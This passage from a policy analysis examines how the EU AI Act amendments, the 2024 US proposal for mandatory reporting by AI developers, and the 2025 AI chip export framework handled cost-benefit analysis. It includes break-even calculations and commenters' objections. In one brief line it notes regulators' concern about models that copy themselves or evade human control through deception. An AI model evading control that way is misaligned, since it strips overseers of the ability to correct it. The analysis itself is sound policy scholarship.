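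The Commission could still have done a break-even analysis. If the extra duties cost each of twelve developers €10 million a year, or €120 million in total, they would break even by cutting the annual probability of a €1 trillion disaster by about 0.012 percentage points. The median specialist in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey put the yearly risk of an epidemic on that scale at 1.5% once AI could match expert virologists, so the duties would have to remove less than 1% of that risk, or about 14% if only deaths in the EU count. The €10 million is a guess, but the Commission could have asked developers for a better figure. Critics could then have debated whether testing and reporting reduce the risk by that much.

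### Whether the threshold is a good one

Ebers, a law professor at the University of Tartu, objects to the threshold on three grounds. CCIA Europe, a trade association for large technology companies, supported his research, but readers can check his objections against later events.

One objection to the threshold is that risk also depends on a model's design, the quality of its training and how people use it. The legislators partly accepted this by letting the Commission designate models on other criteria. The objection has grown stronger with reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024. These models perform better when they spend more computation on each answer, and that computation doesn't count toward the threshold.

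Another is that smaller models can be as risky as larger ones. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the model R1 was built on took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, a third of the threshold. The threshold also covers many models that are no longer near the frontier. By June 2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above it, compared with the two that the Commission had in mind.

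Ebers's third objection is that the threshold was set for political reasons. Citing the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, he argues that France and Germany lobbied successfully to keep their start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, below it. The two governments did press for weaker rules. But a threshold chosen to capture only GPT-4 and Gemini would also have excluded both start-ups, so the motive cannot be inferred from the number alone. Mistral did not stay below the threshold for long, since Epoch AI estimates that training its Large 2 model, released in July 2024, took about twice that amount of computation.

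The Commission kept 10^25 in its guidelines of July 2025, and the 2026 amendments left the threshold alone.

### What the Digital Omnibus on AI changed

In 2025 preparations for the Act's duties on high-risk systems were behind schedule. Companies were supposed to meet these duties by following technical standards, but the European standards bodies missed their deadlines in April and August. Several governments had also not yet named the authorities that would enforce the Act. On November 19 the European Commission proposed its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), amendments meant to simplify the Act and give companies more time.

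Parliament adopted an amended version on June 16, 2026, as recorded in the Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the European Parliament’s first reading* (2026). The Council gave its approval later that month, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The final text, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), took effect on July 27, six days before the first high-risk duties would have started. It differs from the Commission's proposal in several places:

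| Subject | Commission's proposal | Law since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as recruitment (originally August 2026) | Start once standards are ready, by December 2027 at the latest | Start on December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products (originally August 2027) | Start once standards are ready, by August 2028 at the latest | Start on August 2, 2028 |
| Training staff to understand AI | Replace companies' duty with encouragement from governments | Companies must support training but need not guarantee any level of knowledge |
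| Systems in high-risk areas that the supplier considers harmless | No public registration | Registration with less information |
| Marking AI-generated content from systems already on sale | Start by February 2, 2027 | Start by December 2, 2026 |
| AI that makes sexual images without consent, or child abuse material | No new ban | Ban from December 2, 2026 |

The new law also lets companies with up to 750 employees use simpler documents, as smaller firms already could. It makes the Commission's AI Office the sole supervisor of many systems whose supplier also built the underlying general-purpose model. AI in machinery now falls mainly under machinery rules. The standards are still late, and by October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management.

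### The savings estimate

The Commission gave its reason for skipping an impact assessment in a few lines. It called the amendments "technical in nature" and said that there were no policy options that "could meaningfully be tested and compared". Its staff instead wrote an analysis of the effects, the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which puts the savings at €297.2–433.2 million a year:

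| Change | Saving per year | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| End companies' duty to train staff | €222.75 million | 222,750 companies save €1,000 each |
| Delay the high-risk duties | €68–204 million | Missing standards would raise costs by 34% |
| Move supervision to the AI Office | €3.7 million | Governments need 62 fewer officials |
| Simpler documents for mid-sized firms | €2.5 million | 1,250 companies save €2,000 each |
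| End registration of systems considered harmless | €148,500 | 1,485 companies save €100 each |

The staff published enough detail for a reader to check most of this. They started from 38,000 mid-sized firms and assumed that 41% use AI, that a third of those develop it, and that a tenth of the developers have high-risk systems. Those assumptions give about 520 companies and a saving of about €1 million, not the staff's 1,250 companies and €2.5 million. Leaving out the 41% gives a number close to 1,250.

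The 34% comes from a survey of companies that had signed the AI Pact, a voluntary pledge to prepare for the Act. The staff seem to have taken the middle of each range of answers, counted "over 80%" as exactly 80%, and treated the 40% of respondents who gave no figure as expecting no increase. Without those respondents, the average is about 57% and the saving rises to €113–340 million. The survey's percentages could come from as few as 15 answers, so neither average is very reliable.

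The staff applied the 34% to the compliance costs in the 2021 assessment. They also reused its assumption that 5–15% of AI systems would be high-risk. Critics and defenders had disputed that range in 2021 without settling it, and four years later the Commission had no better evidence for it.

The largest estimated saving comes from removing the duty to train staff. Commission staff noted that the 2021 assessment did not cover this duty because Parliament and the Council added it during the original negotiations. The first official estimate of its cost came when the Commission wanted to remove it. Commission staff thought that companies would do some training anyway and assumed an extra cost of up to €1,000 per company. This assumption accounts for between half and three-quarters of the total estimated saving. Parliament and the Council then kept a weaker training duty on companies and also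 kept registration, so the headline saving no longer applies to the law they passed.

### What the staff left out

*The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026), published by the Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank, criticises Commission staff for counting savings but hardly any costs, and for testing no alternatives. It argues that they could at least have compared the proposal with leaving the Act unchanged. Ending registration would save €100 per company but could make the Act harder to enforce. Companies that had prepared for August 2026 might have to pay twice to comply.

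The delay matters most because people would go without the protection of the high-risk rules for at least a year. The staff accepted that this could postpone benefits for fundamental rights, and called it proportionate. They argued that the amendments would not affect safety because they would not change which systems the Act covers or what it requires, but the rules cannot prevent harm until they apply. The 2021 assessment had not quantified the harm the rules would prevent, so the staff had no estimate of the harm from the delay to subtract from the savings.

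In a break-even calculation that values a life at €10 million, the €68–204 million a year that the staff credited to the delay justifies it only if the rules would have prevented fewer than about 7 to 20 deaths a year, or the same amount of other harm. The Commission can reasonably reply that companies could hardly have complied without standards, so the rules would have prevented little harm in their first year. The staff made a version of this argument in words, but an estimate of how many companies were ready would have made it more convincing.

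### The critics and the Ombudsman

EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, asked national governments to send the wider package of digital amendments back to the Commission for a proper assessment (EDRi, 2026). Later, with eight other organisations, it urged Parliament to reject the AI amendments. In *The AI Omnibus* (2026), EDRi accuses the Commission of relying on "reality check" meetings with industry and making little use of the Act's advisory forum. It also warns that the delay gives suppliers a reason to sell systems early, because a system on the market before the new deadline may escape the duties unless the supplier changes it substantially.

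The same paper criticises the new ban on sexual images as rushed, though aimed at a real harm. Parliament and the Council added this ban without an impact assessment too, but they explained at some length in the recitals why they thought it proportionate, which they did not do for the 10^25 threshold.

Criticism also came from people who wanted a looser Act. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU only gave itself more time. *A Digital Omnibus*, a study by Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė for Parliament's internal market committee, examines overlaps between the EU's digital laws and identifies disputes over legal certainty, enforcement and rights. The study helped members find the disputed points, but it could not replace an estimate of what their amendments would do.

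The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, has criticised the Commission for skipping assessments of other proposals, but not of the AI amendments. Her *Decision on the European Commission’s compliance with its ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2026) concerns three sets of proposals, on corporate sustainability, migrant smuggling and farm policy, all of which the Commission had called urgent. The Commission gave its own departments less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on the sustainability proposal. The Ombudsman found that the shortcomings together amounted to maladministration. She closed the cases on June 23, 2026, a week after Parliament voted on the AI amendments, but will watch how the Commission revises its rules.

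The Commission promised to record and explain such exemptions and to publish the evidence within three months of a proposal. It also listed the circumstances that can make a proposal urgent, including a "political context creating a need for urgent action". The groups that had complained thought this far too vague. The promises would have changed little for the AI amendments, because the Commission exempted them as technical rather than urgent and published its supporting analysis on the same day as the proposal.

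### The Cloud and AI Development Act

The Commission did write an impact assessment for another AI measure at about the same time. The Cloud and AI Development Act is meant to expand Europe's data centres and reduce its dependence on foreign cloud companies. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board reviewed the draft assessment three times, and the European Commission released all three opinions:

| Draft sent to the Board | Opinion | Main complaints |
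|---|---|---|
| December 10, 2025 | Negative | No clear account of why European cloud firms were losing ground; no clear definition of "sovereign" services; implausible ratios of benefits to costs |
| February 25, 2026 | Negative | Measures still too vague to assess; costs of switching suppliers missing; benefits probably too high |
| April 30, 2026 | Positive | Switching costs missing from the summary table; no explanation for a 50% threshold for dependence on a foreign country |

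In the February draft, the department admitted that it had chosen some assumptions arbitrarily, including the growth in European firms' market share and the price premium for sovereign services. The Board objected that these assumptions seemed to drive the results. It told the department to seek political guidance on whether to continue, and the department then submitted another draft.

The Board's opinions record changes to the objectives and measures as well as to the analysis. In January the Board asked what "sovereign" meant, and by April the draft assigned uses to four levels of sovereignty. The Board asked how officials would identify countries on which Europe depends too much, and the department supplied the 50% threshold. The department also described the cost of moving data and software to a new supplier, though only in a box and an annex.

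All this took less than five months, which weakens the argument that fast-moving technology leaves no time for an assessment. The AI amendments had no impact assessment for the Board to review, so it had no occasion to ask why training would cost each company €1,000. But outsiders had no part in this stage.

### The four questions

1. **Was an analysis required?** For the rules on general-purpose models, only if Parliament or the Council thought it necessary. For the 2026 amendments, the Commission's guidelines call for an assessment when it expects significant effects, and it avoided one by calling the changes technical. The Cloud and AI Development Act needed one, and the Board sent it back twice.
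2. **Did it state assumptions about the probability of a catastrophe, the loss, and how far the rule would reduce the risk?** No. Parliament and the Council wrote rules against systemic risk and published a number for computation but none for the risk. The staff analysis of the 2026 amendments gives only savings, and the Board's complaints about the cloud assessment concern markets and dependence on foreign suppliers.
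3. **Did outsiders contest those assumptions?** They contested their absence. Ebers attacked the evidence for the threshold, and the Jacques Delors Centre attacked the staff for ignoring the risks of delay. Neither had an official estimate of catastrophic risk to dispute.
4. **Did the measure change as a result?** The threshold is still 10^25. Parliament and the Council did keep registration and part of the training duty, and EDRi and its allies had campaigned to save registration. But their argument was that the public needs to know about these systems, and there is little sign that flaws in the savings estimate mattered. The cloud measure did change after the Board criticised its analysis, before the public had seen either.

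## The 2024 US proposal for mandatory reporting by AI developers

On September 11, 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring companies that train the largest AI models to report to the government every quarter. Unlike the EU's duties for such models, the proposal was an agency rule, so the 1993 order on cost-benefit analysis applied to it. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which controls exports and surveys defense suppliers, drafted the rule because President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required the department to collect this information.

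### What companies would have reported

The proposal, which BIS published in the Federal Register (2024), would require a company to notify BIS if it was conducting, or planned to conduct within six months, a training run of more than 10^26 operations. That is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The requirement would also apply to anyone who acquired or built a computing cluster that could in theory perform more than 10^20 operations a second and had links between its machines faster than 300 gigabits a second.

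The notice itself would be an email, due in the middle of January, April, July and October. BIS would then send questions, which the company had to answer within 30 days, and any follow-up questions within seven. They had to cover:

- the company's training plans, and how it protects training from interference
- who owns and holds the model's weights, and how they guard them
- the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately look for flaws and dangerous behavior, and what the company did about them
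- anything else that bears on the model's safety or on national security

BIS could add other topics. It was particularly interested in tests of whether a model makes biological weapons easier to obtain, finds and exploits software flaws, or can copy itself. Its definition of the relevant models also mentions evading human control through deception. The EU's legislators had much the same dangers in mind when they wrote about systemic risk.

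BIS had already sent a compulsory survey on these subjects to selected companies in January 2024, and the rule would have made such surveys regular. Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, explains that companies could have faced civil and criminal penalties for failing to answer. The rule would not have limited what companies could train or release, and BIS would have kept their answers confidential.

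### What BIS published about costs and benefits

Federal agencies usually close a proposal with a few paragraphs on how it complies with the general laws and orders on rulemaking. BIS called this part "Rulemaking Requirements" and made four statements in it:

| Law or order | What BIS stated |
|---|---|
| Executive Order 12866 (the 1993 order) | The rule is a significant regulatory action |
| Paperwork Reduction Act | All companies together would spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports |
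| Executive Order 13132, on federalism | The rule does not affect the states' powers |
| Regulatory Flexibility Act | Between zero and 15 companies exceed the thresholds, and none is small |

BIS described the benefits in words but did not estimate their size, and it gave no cost in dollars or probability of harm. Officials would learn how many companies were building such models, whether the military and its suppliers could rely on them, and how well developers protected them from attack. Officials could also prepare for enemies who might use the models to develop weapons. BIS mentioned that accidents with unreliable models could cause injury or death, without saying how often it expected them.

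Under the 1993 order, a significant rule needs only the shorter assessment unless it would do material harm or reach the dollar threshold, which was $200 million a year in September 2024. Fifteen companies would have had to spend more than $13 million each to reach it. BIS did not name the criterion that made the rule significant, but the one for novel legal or policy issues fits best. The order requires an agency to release the shorter assessment after it publishes a rule, but not to print it in the notice. BIS neither printed nor mentioned one, so readers of the proposal could not tell what the assessment contained.

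OIRA counts benefits as well as costs toward the threshold for a full analysis. If BIS had believed that the reports would cut the annual probability of a $1 trillion disaster by 1 in 5,000, the benefit would have been $200 million a year and the rule would have needed the full analysis. An agency therefore can't know whether a low-cost rule against catastrophe requires a full analysis until it estimates the rule's benefit. The BIS proposal is a very clear example of the low-cost rules for which the Legal Priorities Project had wanted a full analysis.

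The Paperwork Reduction Act of 1995 requires an agency to get approval from the budget office before it collects information from the public. BIS already had approval for its surveys of defense industries, which mostly cover topics such as employment, supply chains and finances, and planned to use it for the AI reports too. It judged that another 5,000 hours a year did not change the overall estimate for those surveys. It therefore did not explain how it had arrived at 5,000, what an hour costs, or how long each report would take. If all 15 companies reported, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or about two weeks of one person's time per quarter. BIS could draw on its January survey, but it had not yet written the questions for the quarterly reports and could change them at any time.

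BIS estimated the number of companies because of the Regulatory Flexibility Act, which lets an agency skip the analysis of effects on small businesses if it certifies that the rule will affect few of them. BIS could reasonably certify this, because a small business cannot afford 10^26 operations. It used the estimate only for that certification. The estimate also shows how little BIS knew, since its range starts at zero, meaning the rule might apply to no company.

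The legal basis of the proposal may also have discouraged BIS from making an estimate. BIS relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government collect information about industries that support national defense. It therefore had to present the reports as a study of the defense industry's needs, and lives saved in a pandemic do not fit that purpose well. But BIS did not claim the 1993 order's exemption for military functions, and nothing in the Act stopped it from describing the size of the dangers it listed.

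### What commenters contested

BIS gave the public 30 days to comment, half the time the 1993 order recommends in most cases. Much of the argument was about whom the rule should cover.

The Center for Data Innovation, the think tank that had published the €31 billion estimate for the EU's AI Act, was less critical of this measure in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule*. It agreed that the government would benefit from knowing more about the industry. Its main objection was that computation is a poor measure of risk, as Ebers also argued about the EU's threshold. It wanted BIS to set performance thresholds, and pointed out that in draft guidelines that July, the AI Safety Institute, also part of the Commerce Department, had recommended judging models by their capabilities.

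This is a fair criticism of computation as a measure of danger, and DeepSeek's R1 supported it a few months later. It is less convincing as an argument against requiring advance notice, because a company knows how much computation it plans to use before it trains a model but can only measure the model's performance afterwards. The rule would not have covered R1 at any threshold, because it applied only to American companies and people in the United States.

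The think tank also worried about open-source projects. These may have many contributors and no clear owner of the model, and a duty to report on ownership and security could discourage people from contributing. BIS's count of companies partly addressed this concern, because volunteers could hardly afford a run of 10^26 operations. Among open-source developers, the duty would fall mainly on large companies that publish their models' weights. The think tank did not estimate the burden or mention the 5,000 hours.

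The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, thought the rule too weak. Its comment, by Chaudhry (2024), in *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, asked BIS to require:

- notice of unforeseen dangerous abilities within a week of discovery, in addition to the quarterly reports
- the raw data from red-team tests, including odd results, with anonymous profiles of the testers and their conflicts of interest
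- a confidential way for employees to report dangers without going through their employer
- a registry of large collections of advanced chips, which chip sellers would later have to check by locating the chips electronically

Chaudhry uses an invented example to argue for reporting raw data. Suppose 100 biologists test whether a model helps someone make a biological weapon, and find that it helps by 10% on average. Ten of them might have found that it helps by 20%, and ten that it doesn't help at all. A company that reports only the average hides the 20% results, which matter most because one successful attack could be a catastrophe.

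He also checked the cluster threshold. A cluster that performs 10^20 operations a second can complete a run of 10^26 in a million seconds, or less than twelve days. A cluster a tenth of that size would need about four months, so Chaudhry suggested that 10^19 might be a better threshold for a government that wants to hear about a run before it ends. This is the kind of correction we would expect if the transparency argument is right, since BIS had published a number and an outsider could show what followed from it.

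Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, wrote about the proposal in a blog post rather than a formal comment. He described what three others had asked for:

| Commenter | Request or objection |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Reports twice a year instead of quarterly, more time to answer, clearer definitions, secure handling of answers |
| OpenAI | Standardized questions limited to national security, and limits on how BIS uses the answers |
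| Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group | The Defense Production Act is for emergencies and defense production, not for this |

The last and most basic objection concerned the rule's legality. Bullock conceded that BIS had mostly used section 705 for single studies of an industry (including one of the AI industry in 1994), whereas these reports would continue indefinitely. He still thought the rule lawful, because the statute is broadly worded and defines national defense to include critical infrastructure, and because presidents of both parties have used its powers for purposes such as supplying California with natural gas in 2000 and 2001. The companies most likely to sue had not objected to mandatory reporting in principle.

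None of these commenters could dispute BIS's assumptions about how likely a disaster was, how large the loss would be or how much the reports would help, because BIS had stated none. The think tank came closest when it rejected BIS's unstated assumption that more computation means more danger. Neither the think tank nor the Future of Life Institute asked where the estimate of benefits was, and neither did Bullock, although his institute is the successor of the Legal Priorities Project.

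### What became of the proposal

Bullock expected BIS to adopt some version of the rule soon, unless the next president dropped it. President Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day in office, January 20, 2025, according to *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025). He also froze new and pending rules while his officials reviewed them, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Trump’s Week One Actions on AI* explains.

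According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025), the Department of Commerce's spring 2025 agenda still listed the rule among those at the final stage. The department's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for fiscal year 2026 includes export controls on AI, tariffs on copper and looser controls on drones, but not reporting by AI developers. BIS has not issued a final rule and does not appear to have published a withdrawal.

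Cecot's argument that required analysis makes reversals harder did not apply here. BIS had not finalized the rule and had published no estimate of the benefits the country would lose without it, so the new administration could let the proposal lapse without disputing any numbers.

Mandatory reporting still has advocates. In October 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wanted developers to disclose how they use AI to build new models. The Trump administration had by then drawn up its own framework for AI models but had not made the text public, as *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that month.

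### The calculation BIS could have published

BIS had enough information in 2024 for a break-even analysis, which divides a rule's yearly cost by the loss from the disaster to find how far the rule must cut the disaster's annual probability. It needed only an hourly rate. At an assumed $150 an hour, which has to cover engineers and lawyers, 5,000 hours cost $750,000 a year. For a $1 trillion disaster, the reports would pay for themselves if they cut the annual probability by

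$750,000 / $1,000,000,000,000 = 0.00000075, or about 1 in 1.3 million.

For a $1 billion disaster, the figure is about 1 in 1,300.

Paperwork may be the smallest part of the cost. Companies might delay a release while they answered questions, or the government might delay one after reading the answers. Suppose these wider costs came to $100 million a year, as they would if, for example, officials needlessly held up one model every five years and each delay cost $500 million. The table gives the necessary cut in annual probability with and without these wider costs. The middle column counts only the American deaths in an epidemic that kills 100,000 people worldwide.

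| Yearly cost of the rule | $1 billion disaster | $40 billion disaster | $1 trillion disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperwork only ($750,000) | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 53,000 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| Paperwork and $100 million of wider costs | 1 in 10 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 10,000 |

Including the wider costs makes the target more than 100 times harder to meet. Preventing $1 billion disasters would then be enough to justify the rule only if such disasters would otherwise happen more than once every ten years. An error in the 5,000-hour estimate matters much less. Even if the true figure were 50,000 hours, the reports would have to cut the probability of a $1 trillion disaster by only about 1 in 130,000.

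In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey, the median specialist put the yearly risk of a large man-made epidemic at 1.5% with expert-level AI. For the benefits to match the paperwork costs, the reports would have to remove about 0.005% of that risk if the analysis counted deaths everywhere, and about 0.13% if it counted only American deaths. With the wider costs included, these shares rise to 0.7% and 17%. The specialists thought that safeguards on the models and screening of DNA orders would together remove about 73% of the risk. If the analysis included the wider costs and counted only American deaths, reports alone would have to achieve nearly a quarter of that reduction.

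BIS didn't have the survey in 2024, but it could still have published the table, which would have let commenters be more precise. Reporting twice a year, as Anthropic requested, would have saved at most about $375,000 a year in paperwork. That saving is worthwhile only if less frequent reports raise the annual probability of a $1 trillion disaster by less than about 1 in 2.7 million. A chip registry like the one Chaudhry wanted would cover chip sellers and data centers as well as the 15 companies. If it cost $20 million a year, it would have to cut that probability by at least 1 in 50,000 to be worthwhile. These figures aren't decisive, but people on each side would have had to explain why they found them plausible or not.

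The best defense of BIS is that the reports were partly a way to find out how dangerous the models were. An agency that does not know how many companies are training them can hardly estimate the probability that one will cause a disaster. That explains why BIS gave no probability, but not why it gave no break-even figure, which can be calculated without one.

### Reports reduce risk only if someone acts on them

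A report prevents a disaster only if the company discovers the danger and reports it in time, officials understand the report and decide to act, and their action works. The reduction in probability is the original risk multiplied by the chance of each of these steps, so a reporting rule might not meet even a threshold as low as 1 in 1.3 million.

Take the specialists' 1.5% a year and a $1 trillion loss, and suppose that:

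- the reports reveal the danger in time in half of cases
- officials recognize it in one in five of those
- they act in one in ten of the cases they recognize
- the action works half the time

These four chances multiply to 0.5%, so the reports remove 0.5% of the risk and cut the annual probability of disaster by about 1 in 13,000. That reduction is worth $75 million a year, a hundred times the cost of the paperwork but less than the $100 million of wider costs. All four chances are invented, and other reasonable guesses would give very different answers. If officials never act, the benefit is zero, however large the disaster.

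Officials who act more readily will also act on more false alarms. If they acted in one in five of the cases they recognized, the benefit would double to $150 million a year. But if needless delays doubled as well, the wider costs would reach $200 million, and the rule's costs would still exceed its benefits. It would help if officials could tell real warnings from false ones, which does not depend on the number of hours or companies. Bullock saw the need for this skill as a reason for the rule, because BIS would learn how to read such reports by collecting them. If so, the benefits would be small at first and grow over time.

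BIS left the later steps vague. It wrote that the information would help the government decide whether "action is needed", including to counter dangerous abilities or ensure safeguards against theft and misuse. But the rule gave officials no power to stop a training run or a release. They would have needed another law or the company's cooperation. Because BIS would have kept the answers confidential, outside researchers and the company's customers could not have acted on them either. Clark's later footnote about disclosure rules describes this gap.

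Mandatory reporting can also do harm. The rule would have required companies to share the results of their red-team tests but not to run any, so a company could have avoided disclosing problems by testing less. BIS would also have held descriptions of how the leading developers guard their models, which would be valuable to foreign intelligence services. It called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on storing it. If a leak would cost $10 billion and the collection raised its annual probability by 1 in 1,000, the expected loss would be $10 million a year, more than thirteen times the cost of the paperwork.

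Besides helping to avert a disaster, reports could spare the industry an unnecessary rule by showing that a danger is smaller than officials feared. If such a rule would waste $1 billion, the reports would cover their cost by reducing its probability by 1 in 1,300 a year. This is the option value that the White House budget office describes in its guidance, and it is probably the strongest economic argument for a cheap reporting duty. It too depends on officials reading the reports and being willing to change their minds.

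### The four questions

1. **Was an analysis required?** Only the shorter assessment for OIRA, unless someone had shown that the effects were large enough for the full analysis. BIS printed neither in its notice.
2. **Did it state assumptions about the probability of a catastrophe, the loss, and how far the rule would reduce the risk?** No. BIS published 5,000 hours and a count of companies, and described the dangers in words.
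3. **Did outsiders contest those assumptions?** They had none to contest, and the Center for Data Innovation and the Future of Life Institute did not complain that they were missing. They disputed the numbers BIS did publish for computation, and others disputed the frequency of the reports and the use of the Defense Production Act.
4. **Did the measure change as a result?** No. BIS never issued a final version, so it never had to answer the comments. A new president ended the policy behind the rule, and no argument about its costs or benefits played a visible part.

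## The US rule on exports of AI chips and model weights, 2025 to 2026

Four months after proposing the reporting rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a much bigger one, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It took effect on January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Exporters would need a license to send the most advanced AI chips anywhere in the world. For the first time, they would also need one to send abroad the weights of the most advanced closed models, those whose developers do not publish the weights. BIS made it an interim final rule, so it became law before the public could comment, though companies did not have to comply until May 15.

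### What the framework restricted

BIS had limited chip sales to China since October 2022. Some Chinese companies then bought chips through subsidiaries in countries without such limits, and BIS feared that this would continue and that thieves would copy model weights stored abroad. It therefore extended the license requirement to the whole world, with different treatment for three groups of countries. The table converts the caps from BIS's own unit of chip performance into Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip of the time, at 15,824 units each.

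| Destination | Advanced chips | Weights of the most advanced closed models |
|---|---|---|
| 18 allies, including Japan, Britain and Germany | No license if the buyer certifies that it will follow the rules | No license if the recipient meets security conditions |
| Most other countries, including India, Poland and Brazil | About 1,700 chips per buyer per year without a license; about 50,000 per country for 2025–2027 with one | Presumption of denial, unless the recipient belongs to an American or allied company |
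| China, Macau and countries under a US arms embargo | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |

A government in the middle group could double its country's allocation by giving security assurances. Data-center operators there could also apply for approved status. An approved operator could hold about 40,000 chips per country in early 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027. These chips did not count against the country's allocation, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). American cloud companies could get a worldwide approval if they kept at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and no more than 7% in any one country of the middle group.

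The control on weights applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the reporting proposal. BIS left out models with published weights, and closed models weaker than the best published one. So if a Chinese company published a model stronger than any already published, American companies could export more closed models without a license. That makes sense, because there is no need to steal a closed model when a stronger one can be downloaded.

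### What BIS published about costs and benefits

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts BIS from notice-and-comment requirements and blocks the usual lawsuit claiming that a rule is arbitrary. Because BIS did not have to publish a proposal, it did not have to analyze the effects on small businesses. The 1993 order still applied, since its exemption for foreign affairs does not cover exports of non-defense goods. BIS acknowledged this, repeated the order's instruction to weigh costs and benefits, and reported that the framework was a significant regulatory action.

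BIS then gave only one number, an estimate that exporters would make 800 more submissions. It did not total the hours, but its figures for each form range from about half an hour to an hour and a half, which makes 400 to 1,200 hours. At $150 an hour, the paperwork would cost $60,000 to $180,000, for a rule that governed a trade worth tens of billions of dollars a year.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not say whether the framework reached the threshold for a full analysis, then still $200 million a year. At roughly $30,000 a chip, blocking the export of 6,700 chips in a year would reach that threshold, and a single country's three-year allocation was more than seven times that number of chips. The docket for the rule (BIS, 2025) held 67 comments in mid-May and no supporting documents. If BIS sent OIRA an assessment, it did not post it in the docket.

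BIS described the security benefits without quantifying them. On weights, it called the risks from "even one case of diversion" extreme but gave no probability of diversion. It then adopted a presumption of denial, which is close to the maximin rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case. A few paragraphs later, it used cost-benefit reasoning for open models, concluding that the economic and social benefits of published weights outweighed the risks at the time, but it quantified neither. BIS could defend the difference in method, since no open model was then known to have crossed the threshold.

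BIS disclosed more about its thresholds. It said that controls on models below 10^26 operations would be useless because such models were already stored around the world and available from foreign developers, whereas government experts expected the next generation to make dangerous activities much easier. The EU's legislators gave less explanation for their threshold of 10^25. BIS also wrote that it had set the caps for approved operators after "an extensive analysis" of how large training clusters were and how fast they would grow. It did not publish the analysis but disclosed the main result, that the caps would stay about 12 months behind the leading developers.

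If the cap of 120,000 chips for early 2026 was set a year behind what a leading model needed, BIS must have thought that such a model needed about 120,000 chips in early 2025. That estimate looks realistic, since Elon Musk's company xAI had built a cluster of 100,000 H100s in Memphis in 2024. But BIS left out the value of the delay. Keeping a rival a year behind might make a war or a biological attack much less likely, or hardly less likely, and the framework's merits depend on which.

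### Rival claims about the cost

With no official estimate to debate, companies and think tanks made their own claims. On the day of publication, Ned Finkle, Nvidia's head of government affairs, complained that officials had drafted more than 200 pages in secret, and predicted that the rule would weaken American competitiveness and do nothing for security. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chip companies' trade group, warned of lasting damage as customers turned to foreign competitors. Ken Glueck of Oracle claimed that the rule would shrink the world market for American chip companies by 80%. That figure is hard to believe, because the United States and the 18 allies that kept nearly free access include most of the largest buyers.

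John Villasenor argued at the Brookings Institution that the caps would push countries in the middle group toward other suppliers and so undermine the lead that BIS wanted to protect. Barath Harithas of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) thought the framework could slow the leakage of technology but might also speed the growth of rival suppliers unless Washington kept adjusting it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, supported the rule but asked BIS to lower the 1,700-chip limit on sales without a license, because smugglers could place many orders below it. Nvidia said the smuggling stories that Anthropic had cited were tall tales.

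These people disagreed less about values than about four facts.

The cost of the export caps depends partly on whether a refused export is a lost sale. In early 2025 Nvidia could not meet demand for its newest chips, so a chip that Malaysia could not buy would probably have gone to a buyer in Texas. Suppose the caps stopped 100,000 exports a year at $30,000 each, and Nvidia keeps three-quarters of the price after paying for production. Nvidia would lose $2.25 billion a year if nobody else bought the chips, and close to nothing if Americans bought them at the same price. To justify the larger loss by preventing a $1 trillion disaster, the export framework would have to cut the disaster's annual probability by about 1 in 440. The reporting proposal needed a cut of only 1 in 1.3 million to cover its paperwork, so an official cost estimate would have mattered far more for the export framework.

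The critics worried more that customers would leave for good, which depends on whether anyone else could supply them. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that the Chinese company Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and would probably deliver most of them inside China. Even if Huawei had exported every one, they would have filled the default allocations of about four countries. The danger of losing customers to China was therefore real but not immediate, and an analysis could have compared it with the security gain year by year.

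People also disagreed about how many chips were being smuggled. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. At the low end, worldwide licensing looks excessive for such a small problem. At the high end, smugglers brought several times as many chips into China in one year as the framework would have allowed India in three. BIS cited press reports of diversion but gave no estimate.

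Finally, the framework assumed that computing power largely determines what a model can do. DeepSeek released R1 a week after the rule took effect, and many people took it as proof that clever engineering could replace chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in May 2025 that events had disproved the framework's assumptions. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told an interviewer in 2024 that his company's main problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Liang's account supports the BIS assumption, and it is more credible than Huang's because Huang had a financial interest in selling chips.

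### A repeal by press release

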